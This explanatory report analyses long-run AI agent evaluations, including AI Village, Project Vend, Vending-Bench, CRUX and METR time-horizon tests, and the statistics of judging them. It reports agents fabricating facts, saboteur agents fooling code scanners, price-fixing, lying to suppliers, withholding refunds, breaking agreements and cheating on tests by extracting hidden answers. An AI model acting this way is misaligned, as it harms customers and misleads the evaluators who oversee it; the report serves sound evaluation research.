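AI Digest has occasionally run experiments as well as observing the agents. In August 2025, the agents competed for a week to complete as many games as they could. Some announced in a shared chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. According to Tekofsky, the agents that switched completed more games than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without the shared chat, the agents kept playing whatever game they had tried first.

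This comparison is the Village's best evidence about what caused a behaviour, because the organisers deliberately changed one thing and the behaviour changed too. A reader of the original logs alone could have argued that the agents would have switched games anyway after getting stuck. Tekofsky doesn't report how many times the team repeated the goal or what the scores were, so the size of the effect is unknown.

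The organisers also tested the scaffold by adding a second Claude Opus 4.5 agent, this one with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Over four months, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two agents. Binksmith concludes that the Village's scaffold probably doesn't hold the models back much. But the agents shared a village and could learn from each other's work, which would tend to make them look more alike than if they had run separately.

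### A smaller fundraiser and a game of sabotage

The first fundraiser, in spring 2025, raised $1,984. A year later, newer models given a similar goal and a similar number of hours raised $510 (Tekofsky 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*).

She rightly doesn't conclude that the newer models are worse at raising money, because conditions had changed. In 2025, people could post in the group chat, and those viewers made most of the donations. By 2026, the chat was closed to them and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and they then directed most of their promotion at other AIs. One agent running on Claude Opus had posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for agents.

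The organisers' rules probably mattered too. After the 300 emails, they told agents not to send unsolicited messages. Kozobarich writes that in a recent Village fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents had rules against contacting strangers and put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into finding donors. It's hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the agents' choices and how much from restrictions that didn't exist the year before.

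In March 2026, the organisers had 12 agents build a role-playing game together. Each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could call up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that only two agents succeeded as saboteurs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on their second attempt. The other agents had built scanners that searched new code for egg-related words, and Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg shape.

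The agents were bad at judging who was innocent. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read irregular spacing in GPT-5's code as a message in the letters E and G. The rest of the group voted with it to remove GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. In another incident that Kozobarich describes, Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the chat that it was the saboteur, then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped record of the message, but some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first pointed it out apologised for spreading unverified information.

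The game shows that some agents can deceive others when the rules call for it. It provides little evidence about whether they would do so uninstructed, and it can't be used to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled a one, so they never had a chance to deceive anybody. Tekofsky credits the two successes to learning from earlier attempts, which is plausible, but a second attempt also gives an agent another chance to succeed by luck. The individual outcomes are also hard to classify. In the same post, she writes that GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage, got cold feet, and got caught. All three may be true of different moments, but anyone counting successes and failures would need a rule for which one to record.

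### Project Vend and other shops

Since June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that sets up businesses for agents to run, have had Claude manage a small shop in an experiment called Project Vend. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a survey of real-world evaluations, and an essay of the same title by Kapoor and colleagues describes three phases of the experiment.

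In the first phase, Claudius, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran an automated shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks. It managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who found many ways to manipulate it. The second phase added more locations and newer models, and staff at the *Wall Street Journal* tried to break the system. At one point, the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts. Anthropic's improved version advertised a profit every week, but the journalists still talked it into giving everything away. In the third phase, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and made it responsible for branding, choosing products and hiring human staff.

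In the second phase, the shop could report profits while it served people who mostly wanted snacks, and still fail once a group of customers set out to exploit it. Both results are valid, so a profit figure needs some description of the customers.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers a wider network of seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One agent ran a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and let him pay with the credit he had just bought. When it reported the situation to Andon Labs, it called his purchase a major cash injection. It eventually cancelled the happy-hour orders.

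Nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found involved making something up to satisfy a customer. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when a staff member challenged it, the agent gave the tool's name and listed its inputs. Another agent, running on a smaller OpenAI model, told a customer that a pricing team made its decisions. When asked for the team members' names, it noted in its reasoning that it had none and should not fabricate real names, then gave four names anyway. A search for stated intent to fabricate, like the one in AI Village, could classify that case either way.

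At AI companies, somebody at every location tried to trick the agent on most days, and Andon Labs welcomed this as free safety testing. One group copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no sale went through because a person has to approve each purchase. These attempts help find weaknesses, but a shop with ordinary customers would presumably fail less often in these ways.

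### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose the name "open-world evaluations" for projects like these and want evaluators to run them more systematically. They place these evaluations at the top of a scale of increasing complexity. The scale starts with question-and-answer tests, followed by open-ended chat and then agent tasks scored only on the outcome. The next level is agent tasks, including METR's time-horizon tests, where evaluators also analyse the logs. In open-world evaluations, agents work on a few long tasks in real settings, and people judge the results mainly by reading what happened.

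They give five criteria, none of which is decisive on its own:

- The evaluation takes place in a real setting, with live users or services.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is one task, or a handful, rather than a large set.
- People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- The evaluators rely mainly on close analysis of the logs, not on an average score.

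AI Village fits all five fairly well. Emergence World, with its simulated town and fixed indicators, is a borderline case at best.

The argument for this approach is that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. A low score may only mean that a website asked the agent to prove it was human. Someone overseeing a single long run has time to help the agent past such obstacles, which isn't feasible in a large benchmark.

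To try out the method, the team started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). For its first test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It produced a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The whole run cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app took $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. (Partway through, without any prompting, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.)

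The agent needed five interventions. The team attributes four to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one to the agent, which couldn't find login details it had received earlier. The most worrying thing the agent did, which the number of interventions doesn't capture, was to make up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the team for one. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on how often it needed avoidable help, and an agent that makes up a number does better on that measure than one that asks. They acknowledge that telling it this may have encouraged it to make up the number.

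The team only discovered the phone number when reading the logs, which is one reason they advise evaluators to record when, why and how people stepped in. Without that record, a reader can't separate the agent's work from its helpers'. In one project that Kapoor and colleagues survey, two agents left alone failed to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer, and faked solutions instead. One of them succeeded with human guidance. A report that mentioned only the success would badly overstate what the agent could do by itself.

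They also recommend that evaluators publish the logs. Others can then check the claims and look for things the organisers missed, although they can't repeat the run, because the internet and the people in it will have changed. AI Digest opened more than a year of Village records to researchers in June 2026 and has since offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing them. Outside readers are especially valuable because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, the only account of a real-world evaluation often comes from the people who ran it.

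### What one occurrence can establish

Tekofsky calls the events in AI Village "existence proofs" because they show that current agents can do something, though another run might have gone quite differently. The events are therefore better evidence of agents' abilities than of their tendencies.

A single success can matter when the question is whether an agent can do something at all. CRUX ran its app test only once, so the agent's true success rate could be far below 100%. But even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, a spammer would get an approved app for about $250 on average, at $25 per attempt to build and submit, not counting the cost of waiting for Apple. That would give Apple good reason to prepare, and the team warned it four weeks before publishing its results. The agent knew about the test, but this didn't matter much, because wanting to impress the evaluators wouldn't make it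 able to publish an app.

Almost any language model will eventually say something false, so people learn little about a model's tendencies from one false statement. They need to know how often it happens and under what conditions, which a single run can't show. A behaviour that occurs in only 5% of runs still has a 5% chance of appearing in the first one.

How organisers choose what to report makes this worse. If there are 100 surprising things an agent might do, each with an independent 5% chance of happening in a given run, five will happen on average, and those five will make an interesting article. A second run would probably repeat none of them and produce about five others. Both articles would be accurate without describing what the agent usually does.

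AI Village has watched some agents long enough to show that a few of their habits are more than one-off events. GPT-5 and o3 worked on spreadsheets instead of their assigned goals for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks acting as if faults in its computer had trapped it, when it was mostly misclicking. But fifty days of a habit in one agent are not fifty independent observations, because the agent's memory carries over from day to day. Tekofsky notes that Gemini had recorded many supposed bugs in its notes, which made it more likely to treat the next misclick as another bug, and that a fresh copy might never have developed the habit.

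Claims about whole model families, such as that Claude agents exaggerate or that Gemini agents despair, have somewhat more support, because several models from the same company have taken part. But the agents share a chat and can pick up each other's habits. For example, the Claude agents that wrote the false emails were all reading the same messages about Heifer.

### What the organisers change

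AI Digest says it doesn't reward or select agents on their success, which fits the definition of an observational evaluation, but the organisers do act on what they see. They removed o3 after it repeatedly spread false information for months, and they retired xAI's Grok 4 because it couldn't work with the scaffold. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro what Tekofsky calls possibly the first mental health intervention for an AI. When the agents ran a study with human participants, the organisers intervened to stop them from unintentionally misleading people about payment and ethics approval.

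Binksmith says the team now sends one to four steering messages in a typical week, all visible in the chat. The organisers have also made longer-lasting changes. They added reminders to the Gemini agents' prompts about mistakes those agents kept making, and at times they have put the most capable models in a separate chat room. Kozobarich also mentions an automatic nudge for agents that sit idle.

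These decisions are sensible, but they complicate the Village's main claim about progress, which is that agents from late 2025 stay on task longer and make things up less than those from earlier in the year. The newer models probably are better, but they also worked with improved instructions and, eventually, without o3, which had misled other agents. Removing the agents that cause the most trouble would make the remaining group look better even if no model had improved.

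The claim that agents became more independent has a similar problem. Tekofsky lists $200 in merchandise sales among the agents' achievements after the organisers closed the chat to people, but later in the same post she says they closed it midway through the sales competition. Binksmith says viewers could post until August, after the competition had ended. Some of the $200 may therefore have come in while people could still help.

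The email rules are the clearest obstacle to later comparisons. Agents now need the organisers' approval before they contact a stranger, and the organisers refuse any message that doesn't offer the recipient substantial value. False emails could therefore stop reaching people even if the models were no more honest. The refused requests would be better evidence of a change in honesty.

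## What happens when a long run has a score to maximise?

The agents in AI Village had goals, but the organisers didn't rank the agents by a single number. Andon Labs does rank them that way in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year and its score is the money in its account at the end. The company also reads the logs to find out how the agents made their money. Several models fixed prices with rivals, lied to suppliers or withheld refunds. It's hard to tell how much of this comes from the models and how much from being told in the prompt that only money would count.

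### A year with one machine

Each run starts with one agent, one machine and $500. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates with them, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, which it owes even when nothing sells. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others deliver late. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a description by a research group that tracks AI progress, the second version added complications like these and drew on lessons from real deployments. (The original version also led to Project Vend, which Anthropic describes as a logical next step from the simulation to a physical shop.)

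A simulated year takes thousands of messages and many millions of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The scaffold regularly replaces older parts of this history with a summary, and the agent can keep its own notes. Sending an email or making a payment takes simulated time, so the agent must also choose how to use its days. Andon Labs runs each model five times and averages the final balances.

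Anthropic quotes from the prompt in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's tests at release. The agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after one year and is "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits".

An agent's conduct affects its score only if it affects the balance. If the business owes a customer $3.50, paying reduces the balance by that amount, while not paying has no effect unless the customer causes trouble later. Opus 4.6 faced this choice after promising a refund to a customer called Bonnie. In its reasoning, it considered telling her falsely that the money was on its way, but rejected that as dishonest. After that, it weighed only time and money. It thought of ignoring her, then decided to pay because answering more emails would take time worth more than $3.50, and finally leaned towards keeping the money. Anthropic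 notes that the agent was right to take its time into account, because time is scarce in this game.

### Several machines on one street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can trade with one another and have a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. They can also send emails under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an Arena prompt that threatens less profitable agents with shutdown after the year ends.

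Customers in Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, which makes price agreements valuable but fragile. Reece (2026), relaying a TechCrunch article, describes a simulation in which all the agents were paying $1.50 a bottle. The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

At the agreed price of $2.15, each bottle earns 65 cents. If three agents share the customers equally, each earns about 22 cents per customer on the street. If one of them charges $2.14 and every customer buys the cheapest bottle, that agent earns 64 cents per customer, nearly three times as much, until the others respond. Even if the others then cut their prices until nobody makes a profit, a week of unnoticed cheating will have earned as much as nearly three weeks of keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore pays if the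 others are slow to notice or if the year is almost over.

This also makes misconduct hard to count. Price-fixing hurts customers, but breaking a price-fixing agreement usually helps them because someone starts charging less. An agent that made and kept ten such agreements would have broken no promises, yet it would have cost customers more than an agent that broke all ten.

### Five Claude models

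Andon Labs has put successive Claude models through these tests, so we can compare what the models earned with how they behaved. The balance for Opus 4.6 comes from Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the one for Opus 5 from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Most of the other results come from two posts by Andon Labs itself, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

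| Model | Money | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 alone, a record at the time | Price-fixing, lies to suppliers, lies about refunds |
| Opus 4.7 | Still the best score alone in June 2026 | Price-fixing and deception |
| Opus 4.8 | Much less than Opus 4.7 alone; lost to it and to GPT-5.5 in Arena | Price-fixing, but less often; no deception found |
| Fable 5 | Less than Opus 4.7 alone; behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in Arena | Started every cartel in five Arena runs; lied to a supplier |
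| Opus 5 | $11,182 in Arena, the most of three competitors | 11 broken truces, false claims to suppliers, ignored complaints |

The two dollar figures aren't comparable because Opus 4.6 earned $8,018 with no rival agents, while Opus 5's income depended on how two other agents played. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the previous record for running a machine alone, at $5,478.

In Arena, Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating prices with another, and proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Anthropic reports that the model also exploited a rival in a desperate situation and lied to suppliers about exclusivity. Futurism reports that the model steered rivals towards expensive suppliers.

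Most of the failures in Andon Labs' post on Opus 4.8, subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", were bad business decisions that don't seem to result from the model's honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in Arena it kept the price of Coke well above its rivals' after sales had stopped. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Only the weak negotiating looks like a possible result of honesty, since an agent that won't invent a competing offer has less to bargain with.

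Memory probably played a part too. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as at the "High" setting, and the scaffold summarised its history more than twice as often. It earned much more at "High", though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs hypothesises that it earned more at "High" because it could retain information for longer.

Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on conduct. In Andon Labs' business simulations other than the Arena runs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance could explain part of the gap. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But Andon Labs found that the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

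Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted its invitations to form cartels, and GPT-5.5, which never joined. But GPT-5.5 may have profited from the cartels anyway, because it could undercut the other two while they kept their prices high. Blockchain News reports that GPT-5.5 had earlier beaten Opus 4.7 in Arena with cleaner tactics. Neither result shows that honest agents would do best if their rivals were honest too.

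In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. These totals can't be compared fairly without knowing how many agreements each agent made, because an agent that makes more has more to break. But in one clearly deceptive case, Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi K3.

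Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but TechFeed also reports that it ignored complaints that called for a refund. A count of lies to customers would show an improvement over Opus 4.6, even though customers still didn't get their money back.

### Is it the model or the instruction?

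These results could mean that some models are disposed to deceive and collude when it is profitable. They could also be a product of the setup, because the prompt mentions only profit and the situation is obviously a game. In that case, the models might not behave this way in other settings, just as people who bluff at poker aren't usually liars elsewhere.

Anthropic took a position between the two when it discussed Opus 4.6. It called the prompt "unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimization" and said it wasn't certain what role the wording had played. But it advised developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to focus entirely on one narrow measure of success. It did not expect such prompts to do much to enable more extreme deliberate misuse.

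The main evidence for a disposition is that models behave differently in the same game, which the prompt alone can't explain. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Andon Labs found none of the deception in Opus 4.8 that it had found in earlier models. But the models may differ in how literally they take an instruction, or in how readily they treat a simulation as a game, rather than in how willing they are to harm people.

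The models' reasoning gives some support to the second reading. Opus 4.8 asked itself whether it might get reported for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. On another occasion, it declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules". Fable 5 considered not paying a customer, reasoning that customers were part of the simulation anyway. Agents have also shown an interest in how a test works in settings other than shops. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents in a July evaluation had been mainly concerned with how its scorer worked.

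Andon Labs interprets Opus 4.8's restraint as fear of consequences rather than ethics. That fits the quoted reasoning, but it's doubtful how much an agent's written reasons explain its actions. In one run, for example, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later proposed a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs treats this as rationalisation by a model that knows it is doing wrong. That may be right, but in a run this long the scaffold could also have summarised the earlier context and left out the refusal before Fable 5 made its proposal.

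Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's refusals depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm the act does, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. A simpler possibility is that Fable 5's training covered insurance fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't accept that the simulation excuses the conduct. He argues that people can tell a video game from reality, but that it isn't clear models reliably can, as Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* and TechFeed report. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of Opus 4.6 could tell an evaluation from a real conversation, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card. Given one of each,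 the model correctly identified the evaluation 80% of the time and mistook the real conversation for the test the other 20%. A model that cheats only when it thinks nobody real will suffer could therefore cheat real people by mistake. However, the model was asked directly to compare two conversations, so we can't infer from this result how often a model would make the same mistake while running an actual shop.

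Knowing that it is being tested can also improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal pattern in Opus 4.6 that distinguishes a test from an ordinary conversation. In automated audits, the model then behaved moderately worse, mostly by cooperating more with harmful requests and prompts. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, the models use the simulation as a reason to behave worse. Evaluators therefore can't apply one standard correction for test awareness.

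The comparisons between Claude models change the model, but settling the dispute would require changing the instruction while keeping the model and the game the same. If a rule against lying and price-fixing stopped the misconduct, that wouldn't settle it, because a model with a bad disposition might still obey an explicit rule. Removing the pressure would be more informative. Andon Labs could tell an agent to run the business well, without saying that only the balance counts or that the losers will be shut down. If the agent still fixed prices and withheld refunds, it would be hard to blame the prompt. If it stopped, the prompt was probably a large part of the cause.

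The closest existing comparison is Andon Labs' real vending machines, where nearly all the agents' deception involved making something up to satisfy a customer rather than cheating customers for profit. This suggests that the setting matters, but the models were older and staff regularly helped the agents, so the prompt is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

Even if the instruction is mostly to blame, the results matter for businesses. A shop owner who tells an employee to maximise profit doesn't usually add that price-fixing is illegal or that customers should get the refunds they were promised, because the owner expects the employee to know. If an agent takes the same instruction to mean that nothing else counts, it could break the law without the owner wanting it to.

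### Did the developers respond?

Anthropic treated the Opus 4.6 results as a sign of a behavioural problem, although Andon Labs had designed the evaluation mainly to measure capability. After the evaluation, Andon Labs briefly shared transcripts with Anthropic on condition that it use them only to help diagnose the behaviour. That condition would prevent Anthropic from training a model on the transcripts, but would still let it change its training based on what it learned.

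The best evidence that Andon Labs' evaluation influenced a later model concerns Opus 4.8. Some of Opus 4.7's training was meant to teach it how to run a business and how to hold out against hostile agents. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8 because it had turned out to be one cause of misconduct. Andon Labs' findings reportedly played a small part in that decision. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the omission the likely cause of some backsliding in adversarial situations.

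This would explain both halves of Andon Labs' subtitle. Without the training, Opus 4.8 deceived others less and lost far more money to scammers. The same training may have taught Opus 4.7 both to recognise other people's tricks and to use its own. If so, honesty did cost Opus 4.8 money indirectly, mainly because Anthropic had removed skills it needed along with the cheating, rather than because it refused to cheat.

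The later models don't continue the trend. Andon Labs published its Fable 5 results on 9 June 2026, twelve days after those for Opus 4.8, and found a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Developers can work on several models at once and release them out of order, so Anthropic may have made the relevant training decisions for Fable 5 before those for Opus 4.8. The date of a test also doesn't reliably show what it influenced. Andon Labs' post on Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model are both dated 28 May, so Andon Labs presumably had access before the release. Its findings could have reached Anthropic well before the public saw them, but perhaps too late to change that model.

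Opus 5 is the hardest case to explain as a response to the test. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic calls it the "most aligned model to date" on its automated behavioural audit. Within a week, Andon Labs published much less flattering results. Both findings may be correct, because a model's average result across many situations can improve while its conduct in one particular situation gets worse. The Opus 5 card has a section on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute but none on Andon Labs, although Anthropic had included Andon Labs' evidence in two system cards in February. The omission leaves no public account of what, if anything, Anthropic did about the problem, but it doesn't show that the company ignored it.

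Blockchain News, which is not a strong source, reports that OpenAI's chief executive shared GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 in the ranking. This suggests that a good result has some publicity value, which gives developers a reason to improve their scores, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 for the test.

The order of the results doesn't explain why they changed. Between Fable 5 and Opus 5, for example, Anthropic changed the model and Andon Labs changed the rivals, and either change could have affected both how much money the model made and how it behaved. Opus 4.8 is the only model for which there is an explanation connecting a particular training decision with the behaviour Andon Labs observed.

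## How much can a few long runs prove?

Long runs are too expensive for evaluators to do many of them. Andon Labs averages five runs per model in Vending-Bench 2, and Akkil and colleagues report one run of each town. Each run logs thousands of actions, which can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is.

### Ten agents, fewer than two observations

Agents in the same world influence each other, so ten of them don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about a model. When Flora burned the library in the mixed town, nobody could use it, and when one Grok agent punched another, a third often joined in.

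Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. Here it is the share of the variation in agents' behaviour that comes from differences between worlds rather than between agents in one world. If each agent's score has variance σ², the average over *n* agents in one world has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

That is the variance of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent agents. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this effective sample size is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A thousand agents in the same world would count as just under two. If the correlation were 0.1, ten agents would count as about five.

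The 0.5 is only an illustration. Estimating the real figure takes several runs of the same town, because one run per model isn't enough to separate differences between models from differences between runs. It is safest to count each run once.

A clean record over a few runs proves little. If a behaviour occurs in a share *q* of runs, the chance of five runs without it is (1 − *q*)⁵. This equals 5% when *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 0.45. So a behaviour that evaluators never saw in five runs may still occur in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence. After a single clean run, such as the published Claude town, which had no crimes, the upper limit is 95%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 clean runs.

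This is a little harsh, because it leaves out how much happened inside each run. Thousands of actions without a theft, in a town where theft was always possible, do show that theft is rare under those conditions. But they can't show how often a town develops differently, for example because one agent starts setting fires. Akkil and colleagues write that repeated runs of each town had the same general character. That helps, but they don't report how many runs they did or the results of each one.

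Comparisons between models have the same problem. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the 13 runs with cartels had been distributed at random among the 24, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. With the same proportions in twice as many runs, the probability would be 0.8%. The existing runs are some evidence that Fable 5 colludes more, but not enough to be confident.

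It takes fewer runs to establish a very large difference. If every Grok town died out and every Claude town survived, the same test would give 10% with three runs of each and 3% with four. Four runs per condition, the number in Altera's tax experiment, can therefore establish a very large difference but not a moderate one.

More runs would help, but long runs are expensive. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 short agent tests for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. At the costs AI Village reported in June 2026, the same money would pay for four months of a single world.

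Evaluators should report uncertainty even when runs are expensive, but most don't. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, similarly complain that researchers who simulate societies often present a few selected transcripts and say little about how much the results vary from run to run.

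### Counting lies

More runs would not help if the evaluators miscounted what happened in them. Crimes in Emergence World are easy to count because each one uses its own tool. Lies are harder to identify because they are ordinary speech, so Akkil and colleagues had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50. It flagged 81 as deception, and the table shows what the team found when it checked those 81 against the town's records.

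| Town | Flags | Confirmed | Announced experiments | False | Impossible to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 39 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

Fewer than half of the flags were confirmed lies, and the ranking of the towns depends on the 17 flags that nobody could check. The Claude town has the most confirmed lies, but if all 17 unchecked flags were also lies, the mixed town would have 21 and the Claude town 18.

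All 14 false flags came from the three towns with the most crime. In the Gemini town, for example, an agent complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson. The ledger and the log show that this was true, but the judge flagged it as a fabrication. A town with more crime has more true accusations for the judge to mistake for lies, so this kind of error makes high-crime towns look more dishonest than they are.

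The audit only covered actions that the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many lies the judge missed. Akkil and colleagues confirmed that the judge caught every punch, theft and arson, but those actions can be identified by their tool names. To estimate the number of missed lies, somebody would have to read a random sample of the unflagged actions. Even if they read 300 and found no lies, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 700 missed lies in the full log.

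The judge probably missed some cases. It saw at most 300 characters of each action's details and no context from outside the batch. When a call to the judge failed, the software marked the whole batch as innocent, which affected up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok towns. The judge also came from the same model family as the agents in the Gemini town, and Akkil and colleagues could not say how much that mattered.

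Counts also change with the definition of an offence. Across all categories, the judge flagged 23 actions in the GPT-5-mini town, which had two crimes, and 414 in the Grok town, which had 183. The flagged actions included failed attempts and even an agent's note in its own memory that it had once stolen something. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the team could confirm only two completed deals in all five towns. The offers are the relevant count for studying whether agents are willing to corrupt a vote, and the completed deals for studying whether votes were corrupted.

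An LLM judge can still be very good for finding which parts of the logs people should check, even if it is a poor source of totals. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used one to search their logs and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. The search also exposed a data leak in one of the scaffolds, which had already cost a significant amount to run.

### Eleven hours or 270

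The choice of what to count can matter more than random error. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
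| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures what the model achieves within the rules. This may understate what the model could do without cheating, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

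METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different result from the same model. The confidence interval around 11.3 hours doesn't include the uncertainty about how to score cheating.

### Drift or disposition?

Comparing the agent with a fresh copy is still the simplest way to separate drift from a model's disposition, but a fresh copy lacks useful knowledge as well as bad habits. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of linked tasks on which agents with an active memory system completed over 80%, while agents that relied on a long prompt completed about 45%. In the Claude town, a fresh agent might tell fewer lies about being out of credits only because it hadn't learned that others would send it credits.

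A better control is a copy of the agent with a similar amount of neutral memory. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much a model's tool use deteriorates with biased memories and with neutral ones, and counts only the difference as drift. Every model tested drifted, and a small share of biased memories produced nearly the full effect. An agent's tool use can therefore deteriorate even when most of its notes are sound.

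In a run that lasts weeks, an agent's character may also seem to change because the company has replaced the underlying model. While building their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies do this without changing the model's name or telling users. Evaluators can check by testing fresh copies at the start and end of the run. If the fresh copies have changed too, memory isn't the explanation.

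Removing a suspected cause gives only limited evidence about what changed an agent's behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an agent that worked for a while under an edited description of itself and then got the original back. In one run, its answers stayed almost as far from their starting point as before, apparently because it still had 50 memories from working under the edited description. Deleting those as well would necessarily have restored the old behaviour, because the model would then have received exactly the same text as a fresh copy. Since a full reset always works, it doesn't show which part of the text was responsible.

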